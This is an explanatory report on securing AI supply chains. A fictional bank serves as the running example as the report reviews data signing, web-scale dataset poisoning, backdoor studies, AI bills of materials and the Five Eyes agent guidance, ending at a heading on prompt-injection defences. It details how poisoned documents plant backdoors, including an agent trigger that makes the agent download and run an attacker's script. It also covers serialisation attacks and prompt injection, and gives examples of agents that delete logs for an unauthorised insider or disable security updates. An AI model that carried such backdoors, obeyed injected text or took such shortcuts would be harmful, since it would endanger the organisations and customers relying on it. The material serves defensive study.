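Suppose the bank buys 50,000 labelled messages from a vendor to train its fraud classifier. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns the whole file into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes a single label from "fraud" to "not fraud", the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

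A hash on its own has an obvious weakness. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's website can replace both the file and the hash published next to it. A digital signature solves this problem:

1. The vendor computes the hash *h* of the dataset.
2. The vendor uses a private key, which nobody else has, to turn *h* into a signature *s*.
3. The vendor publishes the dataset and *s*, along with a public key. A certificate authority vouches that this key belongs to the vendor.
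4. The bank computes the hash *h′* of the copy it received.
5. The bank uses the public key to check *s* against *h′*. The check succeeds only if *h′* equals *h* and the signature came from the vendor's private key.

The attacker on the website can still replace the file but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. The NSA and its partners recommend signature schemes that should withstand quantum computers. They want the original data signed and each revision signed by the person who made it.

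The agencies also recommend a signed, append-only ledger of all changes to the data. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without invalidating all the later ones. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the training and audit the database. If the bank later learns that a contractor sold it false labels, it can use the ledger to look up which records came from that contractor and which models it trained on them.

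None of these steps checks whether the labels were right. If the fraud ring slipped 200 false examples into the vendor's collection a week before the vendor signed it, all five steps would still succeed, because a valid signature proves only who signed the data and that nobody has changed it since. Content credentials, which are signed metadata recording a media file's origin and editing history, have a similar limit. The agencies concede that such metadata alone cannot establish whether the content is "true".

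### A web dataset whose pages change hands

The date of the hash matters most for datasets collected from the web. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, because distributing copies would raise storage, privacy and copyright problems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how to exploit this. The paper calls the attack split-view poisoning, because the curator who made the list and the user who downloads from it see different content at the same address.

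Suppose a curator compiles a signed list of web addresses for a million captioned pictures in January, and a small website hosts 300 of them. In June, the site's owner forgets to renew the domain. An attacker buys it for ten dollars and puts poisoned pictures at the 300 addresses. In September, a bank uses the list to download pictures for training an image model. The signature is still valid because the list hasn't changed, but the bank receives the 300 poisoned pictures.

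Whether a hash prevents this depends on what it covers and when someone computed it:

| Hash | What happens in September |
|---|---|
| Of each picture, by the curator in January | The 300 pictures fail the check and the bank discards them |
| Of each picture, by the curator in July | The pictures pass, because the hashes match the attacker's versions |
| Of each picture, by the bank on receipt | The pictures pass, and the bank's own records now certify them |
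| Of the addresses and captions only | The pictures pass, because the hash doesn't cover them |

The last row describes a real case. The makers of LAION-5B, a list of about five billion images, released a version with hashes of the addresses and captions, which did not protect the images. The July row is also realistic. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000. A curator who computed hashes only on release day could have hashed images that an attacker had already substituted.

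Carlini and colleagues estimated that, for $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they priced. To test how much damage a small share could do, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture as intended in 60% of attempts. They also bought some expired domains, logged the requests for six months, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no signs of an earlier attack in the two datasets they searched.

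The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors adopted the remedy from this research. Curators should attach a hash to every item, and users should check it on download and discard whatever fails. This stops later swaps, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hash. Websites often resize and re-encode pictures, so a strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images to guard against a few bad ones. More tolerant hashes, which ignore small changes, would keep most of them, but an attacker can design a picture to fool such a hash.

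Hashes don't protect against poisoned Wikipedia snapshots, because the attacker edits the article before the official copy is made. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. An attacker can make a false edit just before then. Even if volunteers soon revert the edit, it stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of the English articles this way, without accounting for bans or limits on editing. The agencies suggest that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold edits for review before it releases a snapshot.

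Text and images crawled from the open web have no trusted original to hash. The agencies advise developers to trust an item only if it matches across many websites, for example when the same image has the same caption on all of them. They advise organisations that cannot vet crawled data not to use it, at least for now. The bank can follow that advice for its own classifier, but probably not for the language model it bought. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models.

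### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look hard to attack. If a backdoor required 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the percentage of poisoned data can be the wrong measure (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on an amount of data suited to it, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions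 and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured this by comparing how predictable the model's text was with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. The researchers also fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. These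 results suggest that the bank could not protect its model from the fraud ring's chats just by adding more transcripts.

The backdoor was deliberately simple because gibberish is easy to measure straight after the first phase of training, whereas many harmful behaviours only appear once a developer has trained the model to follow instructions. A model that produces gibberish in response to a secret phrase is mostly a nuisance, and Anthropic, in its own account of the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the instruction and safety training that commercial models go through. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened that backdoor. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into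 the training data, so they didn't have to get them past a developer's filters.

The study is therefore good evidence that more clean data does not dilute a simple backdoor, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous one in a commercial model.

### What the 2026 studies add

Two studies from 2026 take up these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training corpus. They estimated the odds in three steps, using saved copies of pages so as not to post anything on real sites:

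- 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated tools could do. The comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, though, because the comments averaged 37.5 words and the poisoned documents in the 2025 study were many times longer.

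Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one brand over another. At the highest dose, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points.

A backdoor with a trigger can be more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the first phase of training, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. The agent was supposed to respond by downloading and running a script from the attacker's website.

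The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did so on 13.1%. Poisoned documents that described the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update, worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. The sample conversations reached 3.2% on the largest model. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks, and they scored about the same as clean models on tests of ability.

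These results required poison in 0.1% of the corpus, which is about 500,000 documents by the researchers' figures. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger (a rare string of characters), the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents are not known to be enough for an attack of this kind. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to backdoor when the same percentage of the data was poisoned, but the models they tested were tiny by commercial standards.

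Few actual attacks are publicly known. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then get around the model's safety rules.

### Which of the guide's controls would catch it

If an attacker posts 250 documents on the web and a developer's crawler collects them, the data is already poisoned when the developer receives it. That timing determines how well most of the guide's controls work.

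| Control | Effect on the 250 documents |
|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | None, because the documents have not changed since the crawl |
| Encryption, access controls, secure storage | None, because the attacker never enters the developer's systems |
| Provenance records | Help to find the documents once someone suspects them |
| Anomaly detection and filtering | May remove gibberish, but often misses natural text |
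| Agreement among many websites | Little use for text, since most honest sentences appear on only one site |
| More clean data | Little or none for a simple backdoor |
| Several models that vote on the answer | Helps only if the models learned from different data |
| Certification by the supplier | Covers only the poison that the supplier knows about |

Filtering is the only one of these that could stop the attack before training, and its record is mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors on 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones written to look like normal training data. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means a detector finds all the poisoned examples and raises no false alarms.

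Even a good filter mainly forces the attacker to post more documents. If it removes nine poisoned documents out of ten, the attacker has to post 2,500 to get 250 through, which is still not many web pages. If it removes 99.9%, the attacker has to post 250,000 and is much more likely to attract attention. The agencies acknowledge this weakness. They call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

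Rewriting training data may work better than searching it for poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes a defence in which a language model rephrases every training example before fine-tuning to remove odd triggers. This improved safety against backdoors by an average of 58.8% and made the process 38.5% slower. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of false claims intact. Rewriting would probably work better against the 2025 attack than against documents that state a malicious rule in plain prose.

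The agencies' advice to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poison now looks doubtful. They published it five months before the study by Souly and colleagues, with the proviso that the poisoned examples must be few. The study met that condition with only 250 poisoned documents, yet the poisoning still worked in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. An organisation that relies on this measure should at least test it by planting a harmless trigger and checking whether the model learns it.

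### What the buyer of a finished model can check

The bank did not train its language model and cannot inspect the training data. It can verify the signature on the model file, but if the vendor's data contained a backdoor, the signed file contains it too.

For this situation, the agencies recommend that the developer disclose its data sources and certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. They advise buyers to be cautious about a model without such a certificate. But a developer whose filters missed the 250 documents could sign one in good faith. More usefully, the agencies suggest that developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. The bank could ask how many planted documents the vendor's filter caught in its last trial, and a vendor that has never run one would have to admit it. A bill of materials would list the datasets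 that went into the model, but it wouldn't show whether they were clean.

The bank can also test the model's behaviour, but it would have to guess the trigger. If the trigger is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take more than 31,000 years. Ordinary quality tests can't be relied on to detect the poisoning, since the poisoned agents passed them.

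Customers with access to a model's weights have more defences against poisoning. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that use the weights and a small set of clean data to detect a poisoned model or suppress its backdoor. A customer with only API access cannot use them. Even with the weights, the methods are immature. *ToxScreen* (2026) introduces a benchmark for recovering triggers from a model when the auditor has neither the training data nor a clean version for comparison, which is the usual position of someone who downloads an open model. *ToxScreen* states that nobody had yet studied defences under those conditions.

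Since the bank cannot rule out a backdoor, it should limit what a backdoor could do. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence because, whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually carry out a particular action, which the operator can block or require a person to approve. If the bank's assistant can read only the account of the customer it is talking to, a hidden trigger cannot make it read anyone else's. The guide's general advice on access controls supports this approach, but its sections on poisoning are almost entirely about data.

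### Drift, and why it is hard to tell from poisoning

The third risk in the guide is data drift, which can happen without an attacker. The bank trained its fraud classifier on messages about missed parcels, and a year later most scammers write about tax refunds. The classifier has not changed, but it catches fewer scams because the messages it receives are different. Drift differs from poisoning, in which someone corrupts what the model learns.

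As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that gradual changes in performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. Their own examples of drift show how unreliable this is. If a data feed switched from miles to kilometres, it would ruin a model's predictions overnight. After a merger, employees' new patterns of access might look like an intrusion.

Failing to detect poisoning is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. A backdoor doesn't change a model's performance until someone uses the trigger, so monitoring average accuracy won't reveal it before then. An attacker can also poison a model slowly enough that the damage looks like drift.

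The bank can narrow down the cause of the decline by keeping an old, signed test set and a hash of the model file. If the hash is unchanged and the model scores as well as ever on the old test, the model is intact and the decline comes from new inputs. If the bank has just retrained the model and the new version does worse on the old test, the bank should examine the data it added. This comparison would expose crude poisoning but not a backdoor.

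The agencies recommend regular retraining on the latest data to correct drift, but this makes the problem worse. Suppose the bank uses customers' reports as labels, and every week the fraud ring reports a few of its own scam messages as legitimate. Accuracy falls slowly, so the bank concludes that the classifier is out of date and retrains it on newer reports, which include more of the ring's false ones.

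## India's AI bill of materials and the 2026 allied paper on AI supply chains

If something goes wrong with the bank's assistant, the cause could be bad data, a flawed program or the model the bank bought. To find it, the bank first has to know what the assistant contains. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists those components. India's CERT-In set out what an AIBOM should cover in July 2025, and in March 2026 eight agencies led by Australia's told organisations to require one. With an AIBOM, the bank can quickly locate a component already known to be faulty, but it has to learn of the fault some other way.

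### What CERT-In wants on the list

CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025) cover five kinds of list, for software, quantum technology, cryptography, AI and hardware. Most of the text is about the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the programs and libraries in a product. The AI chapter is only six pages long. It sets 19 minimum elements:

- Identity: the model's name, version, type, developer and licences.
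- Composition: the software it depends on, its algorithms, the sources of its training data, the individual datasets, and the hardware.
- Use: inputs, outputs, intended uses, uses to avoid, performance metrics and environmental impact.
- Security: encryption and access controls, known vulnerabilities, and a digital signature.

CERT-In's AI list lacks some useful fields that its software list includes: a hash of each component's files, a unique identifier and the date support ends. It also has no separate field for the base model, the model a developer started from. CERT-In advises developers to track a model's versions, retraining and modifications, but as good practice, not as a minimum element. The signature may cover either the model or the list, so a supplier could sign only the list, which would give the buyer no way to check the model file.

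CERT-In suggests including a model's weights in the AIBOM so that others can reproduce its results. This advice suits only open models, because a company that sells its model would be giving a copy to everyone who receives the AIBOM. NSA's 2024 guide instead tells operators to keep weights in a vault.

### Who keeps the list, and whether anyone has to

The supplier should deliver the AIBOM with the product in a machine-readable format, either SPDX or CycloneDX. The buyer then builds an internal version from it. If a supplier has no list, the company that assembles the product can write one. In CERT-In's example for ordinary software, a contractor building an application for a government body writes the list for the database because the database's supplier never made one.

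Organisations should update the AIBOM whenever they add or change a component or model. The bank would need a new version each time it retrains on new transcripts. CERT-In recommends automating these updates and auditing the process regularly. It sets no interval for the AIBOM, although it wants organisations to review their cryptographic and quantum lists at least quarterly.

Errors are easy to make in an SBOM, and even CERT-In's own sample contains them. All four of its components have a version number in one field that contradicts the number in another. The web server Apache Tomcat, for instance, appears as both 9.0.41 and 9.0.71. In a real SBOM, such a mistake could cause a search for a flawed version to miss the component.

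CERT-In writes that all AI products supplied to government, public-sector and essential-service organisations "must" come with an AIBOM. But the sentence appears under the heading "Recommendations". In *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), the law firm AZB & Partners describes the framework as voluntary, though it also sees it as a sign of the government's intent.

Since then, CERT-In has put more pressure on suppliers but has not imposed a legal duty. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), CERT-In's May 2026 blueprint refers organisations back to the 2025 guidelines and recommends AIBOMs for tracking dependencies and provenance. In June, CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026), still using the word "should", advised technology providers operating in India, including foreign ones,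 to give AIBOMs to their Indian customers and to CERT-In itself.

Indian banks may also face pressure from their regulator. KPMG (2025) lists an advisory that the Reserve Bank of India issued in November 2024 on CERT-In's software guidelines. CERT-In published the version with the AI chapter eight months later, so the advisory doesn't settle whether banks need an AIBOM.

### The allied paper and its six components

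The Australian Signals Directorate first published the allied paper on 16 October 2025 and reissued it on 5 March 2026 with seven partners, including NSA. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) confirms the date and the Australian origin. Some of the press credited the paper to NSA, which posted its own copy. TechInformed's headline, for example, referred to "NSA and allies".

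The agencies divide the supply chain into six components. They cover infrastructure and hardware together, and consider most of the risks there the same as those facing ordinary computers.

| Component | Main risks | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poor or biased data, poisoning, exposure of private records | Quarantine and test outside data, check its origin, remove sensitive details |
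| Models | Malicious code in model files, poisoning and backdoors, evasion | Use safe file formats, test performance, keep a registry of approved versions |
| Software | Flawed libraries, malicious packages with names similar to real ones | Scan and test the software, keep an SBOM, apply patches |
| Infrastructure | New protocols between machines that complicate network controls | Separate networks, keep logs |
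| Hardware | Flaws in the drivers and firmware of AI chips | Accept only signed drivers and firmware |
| Third-party services | A vendor's own suppliers, breaches, systems shared with other customers | Assess vendors, put security terms in contracts |

Some file formats store a model as a set of instructions for rebuilding it, which the computer carries out when someone loads the file. In a serialisation attack, the attacker adds harmful commands to those instructions. If the bank loaded such a file, the attacker could take control of the bank's server before anyone used the assistant. The agencies recommend formats that store only the weights and cannot run code, and note that these rarely have significant downsides.

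Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. Changing only the last binary digit of each weight would hardly affect the model's answers, but in a model with eight billion weights it makes room for a gigabyte of hidden data. Ordinary antivirus software may not scan the weights. The hidden code does nothing until another program extracts and runs it, so safe loading and control over what else runs on the server still help.

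It is harder to tell how common these attacks are. The October 2025 edition cited research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. The agencies changed this to "several organisations" in the March edition without explaining why, and it would be unwise to rely on the original figure.

In the October edition, the Australian Signals Directorate described AIBOMs as "emerging" and expected them to help in the future. In the March edition, the agencies told organisations to require and maintain an AIBOM and an SBOM, "or equivalent documentation". They kept the old sentence about emerging AIBOMs in a later chapter, which suggests that their advice changed faster than organisations' use of AIBOMs.

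### Quarantine for outside data

According to the Australian agency's list of changes, the advice to quarantine and test outside data was also new in March. If the bank buys another 50,000 labelled messages for its fraud classifier, it should first store them on an isolated system. Automated tests there check for malicious content, watermarks (hidden marks that can identify where data came from) and signs of poisoning. Only data that passes goes into the bank's own systems.

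Isolation works well against malware. If one of the messages has an attachment that takes over any computer that opens it, the attacker controls only an isolated machine, which the bank can wipe. But isolation doesn't make poisoned labels safer, because they do no harm until the bank trains a model on them. The bank therefore has to rely on the tests, which often miss well-disguised poison.

The agencies apply this advice to "externally sourced data". It would be safer for a bank to include its chat transcripts, because customers wrote half of each chat and a fraud ring can pose as customers. The bank might otherwise leave the transcripts out of quarantine because its own system recorded them.

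For models, the agencies recommend validation when they are retrieved but don't mention quarantine. The case for quarantining models is at least as strong, since loading a model file can run code. NSA's 2024 guide fills this gap with its advice to inspect new models in a separate zone.

### An AIBOM for the bank's assistant

The following list combines some of CERT-In's 19 elements and adds two, which an asterisk marks. All names and numbers are invented.

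| Element | Entry | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version | Teller 3.2 | Bank |
| Type, inputs, outputs | Text generation; reads chat messages and payslips; returns text and account details | Bank |
| Developers | The vendor (base model), the bank (fine-tuning) | Bank |
| Base model* | Corvus 8B, version 2.1 | Vendor |
| Licences | Commercial licence for Corvus; open-source licences for the libraries | Vendor, bank |
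| Algorithms | Transformer language model, fine-tuned on chats | Vendor, bank |
| Software dependencies | Model server 1.4.2, document parser 2.7.0, database connector 5.1.3 | Bank |
| Data sources and datasets | Corvus: "public web pages and licensed text", no datasets named. Fine-tuning: 40,000 chats from January to June 2026 | Vendor, bank |
| Hardware | Two servers with four AI chips each | Bank |
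| Performance | 94% correct on 2,000 test questions | Bank |
| Intended use; uses to avoid | Questions about accounts; no payments or investment advice | Bank |
| Security requirements | Encrypted weights; access only to the account of the customer in the chat | Bank |
| Environmental impact | Servers: 60 megawatt-hours a year. Training of Corvus: not disclosed | Vendor, bank |
| Known vulnerabilities | None on 1 October 2026 | Vendor, bank |
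| Signatures | The vendor's on the Corvus file, the bank's on this list | Vendor, bank |
| File hashes* | One for Corvus as delivered, one for the fine-tuned model | Vendor, bank |

The fraud classifier needs its own list, which is the easier one to complete because the bank trained the classifier itself and knows where every message came from.

### A flaw in a library

Suppose CERT-In publishes a vulnerability note about the document parser. In versions before 2.7.4, a specially made PDF can run commands on the server. The bank's assistant uses the parser to read payslips, so any customer could exploit the flaw.

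The security team searches the bank's AIBOMs for the parser and within seconds finds version 2.7.0 in the assistant. It switches off uploads, installs version 2.7.4, tests the assistant and updates its AIBOM. Without an AIBOM, staff would have to search each server, and might not think of a chat assistant when they read about a flaw in PDF software.

A match doesn't always mean the system is at risk. CERT-In wants suppliers to issue a notice after a new flaw is discovered, using a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), which gives a product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. If the vendor had removed the faulty function from the parser before delivery, the notice would read "not affected" and the bank could leave uploads on. CERT-In's June 2026 guidelines also suggest how fast a supplier should produce a patch for ordinary IT systems.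 For a critical flaw, they suggest an emergency release if attackers could probably exploit it with AI, and a patch within five days if someone reported it through responsible disclosure.

The search can find a flawed component only if that component is on the list. Suppose the flaw is in a compression library that the parser uses internally. If the list included only the components that the assistant uses directly, the search would return no match, and the bank might wrongly conclude that it was safe. CERT-In asks for all the software that a model needs to run, which should include the compression library, but someone has to look inside the parser to find it.

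The list also doesn't reveal a flaw before it becomes public. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and users who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software too. An AIBOM would have correctly recorded the library's name and version at installation, but it would have become useful only once someone discovered the malware and others needed to check whether they had it.

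### A backdoor in the base model

Now suppose an insider at the vendor planted a backdoor in Corvus 2.1 that makes the assistant skip its identity check. Every entry in the bank's AIBOM is still correct. The hash and the signature are valid, the test score is 94%, and the list of known vulnerabilities is empty because only the insider knows of one.

Eight months later, the vendor discovers the backdoor and warns its customers. The bank searches for Corvus 2.1 and finds it in both the assistant and another department's tool for summarising complaints. Without that search, the complaints team might not have heard of the problem for weeks.

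This search depends on the two entries that CERT-In's minimum elements leave out. The bank gave both systems its own names, so an AIBOM that listed only those names might return no match for Corvus. Searching by the hash of the running model wouldn't work either, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. The bank has to record the base model's name and hash before it starts fine-tuning.

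The model is harder to repair than the parser because there may be no corrected version to install. The allied agencies suggest fine-tuning a model, removing some of its weights or compressing it, which can disrupt some kinds of poisoning but often makes the model perform worse. The bank had already fine-tuned Corvus and could not tell whether that had removed the backdoor. The bank would probably do better to return to an earlier model. The agencies' advice to keep a registry of versions the organisation has tested and approved would help with this, provided the earlier version came from a different base model.

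The agencies also propose ways to notice a backdoor sooner, including performance tests, output monitoring and comparison between several models. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, but comparison is more promising. The bank could run the same messages through another vendor's model and trigger an alert when only one of the two skipped the identity check. That could double the running costs, and the agencies concede that such methods may be impractical for lower-risk systems. They also recommend models that report their reasoning, but this is weak protection against a backdoor because the same tampered weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

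### When the supplier keeps the model closed

The bank at least has the Corvus file on its own servers. It would know much less about a closed model that it rented over the internet. Developers of closed models generally publish what their models can do, how they tested them and what customers may use them for. They keep the weights private, and usually the architecture details and the names of the training datasets too.

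The bank could use the contract, the public documentation and its own tests to fill in about ten of CERT-In's 19 elements: name, version, type, developer, licence, inputs, outputs, performance, intended uses and uses to avoid. It would depend wholly or partly on the supplier for the other nine, which include the software, datasets, known vulnerabilities and signature. Those four matter most in an incident, so the AIBOM would be detailed enough for a purchasing department but of little help to a security team.

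The bank may not even know which version of a rented model it is using, because the supplier may change the model without changing its name, and the bank cannot hash a file that it doesn't have. As a rough substitute, it can ask the model the same few hundred questions every week and investigate if the answers change. The allied agencies recommend periodic tests like this, but warn that the comparison is worthless if someone has tampered with the reference data.

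When a list is missing, CERT-In's solution is for the company that assembles the product to write it. That doesn't work here, because a contractor can take an open-source database apart but cannot inspect a model that runs on someone else's computers. The bank should enter "not disclosed" in fields it cannot fill, rather than leave them blank. CERT-In wants organisations to define how their software lists handle "known unknowns", and the same practice would help with AI. When the bank searches for a flawed library, it will know to call the supplier if a field is marked "not disclosed", but it could mistake a blank for a clean result.

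Suppliers have some good reasons for secrecy. A list of exact software versions would help an attacker choose a method, and a list of datasets may contain trade secrets. For software, CERT-In recommends keeping two lists, a public one without sensitive details and a private one for authorised recipients. That could work for closed models too, though it wouldn't satisfy a supplier that doesn't want its customers to know what it trained on. A single bank has little power to insist on disclosure, but a government that buys for all its ministries has more, which is probably why CERT-In directs its strongest wording at suppliers to the public sector.

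If a supplier won't disclose its components, the next best option is a promise to warn customers of problems. The allied agencies advise organisations to ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents on discovery, and to consider contract terms such as audit rights and limits on the use of customers' data for training. If the supplier has promised to report vulnerabilities, the bank doesn't need to know which parser the supplier uses, but it must trust the supplier to check its own component list and tell the bank.

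### What each document lacks

CERT-In is much more precise about the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) than the allied agencies are. It names the fields and file formats, tells buyers to keep their own version, and connects the AIBOM to vulnerability notices. The allied agencies ask for an AIBOM but don't define its contents, apart from advising buyers to choose models whose documentation gives the sources of the training data and known limitations. They refer readers to other resources, including CycloneDX's format for machine learning. A vendor could therefore offer a two-page product description as "equivalent documentation", and the buyer would have no basis in the paper for rejecting it.

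The allied agencies give much more advice than CERT-In on what an organisation should do with the components. CERT-In's AI chapter contains no advice on safe file formats, quarantine, a registry of approved models or contract terms about customers' data. A bank that relied on that chapter alone could correctly record a model file's name, version and licence and still have its server compromised by loading the file.

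## The Five Eyes guide to AI agents, and prompt injection

A component list helps the bank find out what its assistant contains, but it doesn't limit what the assistant can do while running. Such limits matter more for an AI agent, because it acts on its own plans. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and the other Five Eyes agencies published a 30-page guide to AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls it the first Five Eyes cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents.

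The agencies describe an agent as a language model combined with tools, outside data sources, a memory and a way of planning. Unlike a chatbot, it can pursue a loosely defined goal over many steps, and some agents create other agents to handle subtasks. Each added component gives an attacker another way in. For example, an agent that monitors e-mail might read a phishing message and follow its instructions to download malware.

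Suppose the bank now turns its assistant into such an agent. It answers customer-service e-mails as well as chat messages, and it can look up accounts, change contact details and send e-mail.

### Five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners begin with privilege, because an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do. In their example, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To save time, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and doesn't review that access after launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. Nobody notices at first, because the actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent. This is a "confused deputy" attack, in which a program with high privileges acts on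 behalf of someone who lacks them.

Design and configuration risks come from poor choices before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the old permissions and can make account changes that should each require a new check. Because the organisation has not separated its systems well, the attacker can also reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

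The example for behaviour risks is an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Behaviour risks also include harmful shortcuts that need no attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. The gym-booking agent of August 2026 also broke rules to complete its task.

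Structural risks arise when several agents depend on one another. For example, a small coordination flaw can make the agents repeatedly revise their plans and pass vague subtasks around until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, an agent produces false output, and the others accept it. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data.

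To illustrate accountability risks, the agencies imagine several agents making an error when they jointly approve a payment or update a record. Because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are scattered, the organisation struggles to work out which agent or design choice caused the error, or who is responsible.

The five groups overlap. Excessive access causes much of the damage in the purchasing, support and patching examples, although the agencies put the three in different groups. The patching agent caused harm because it had permission to delete logs for anyone who asked, not because it misunderstood the request. The groups are therefore more useful as a checklist for designers than as a way to classify incidents.

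### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

Prompt injection can cause several of these failures. It resembles an older flaw called SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. Suppose the bank's website asks for a customer's name, and a program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read or change the entire database.

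Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query:

1. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name.
2. The database works out what the command means. Nothing that arrives later can change that meaning.
3. The program sends the visitor's text separately, and the database uses it only as a name to search for.

If the visitor types a command, the database simply looks for a customer with a very strange name.

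A language model has no such slot. The bank's program writes an instruction such as "Answer this e-mail politely", adds the e-mail, and gives both to the model as one sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. The bank can label the e-mail as data, but the label is also text in the sequence. It makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the e-mail, but the model may still follow them.

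In December 2025, David C, NCSC-UK's technical director for platforms research, warned security professionals against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. The post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent such attacks completely, because current models don't separate instructions from data. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use.

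This argument explains why no one can guarantee that a current model will ignore injected instructions. It doesn't show that attacks must often succeed, because their success rate depends on the model and its defences. But the history of SQL injection is a reason to act early. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to rely on SQL, and it took a decade of breaches before they became rare, even though a complete remedy existed. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications.

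### What tests of the defences found

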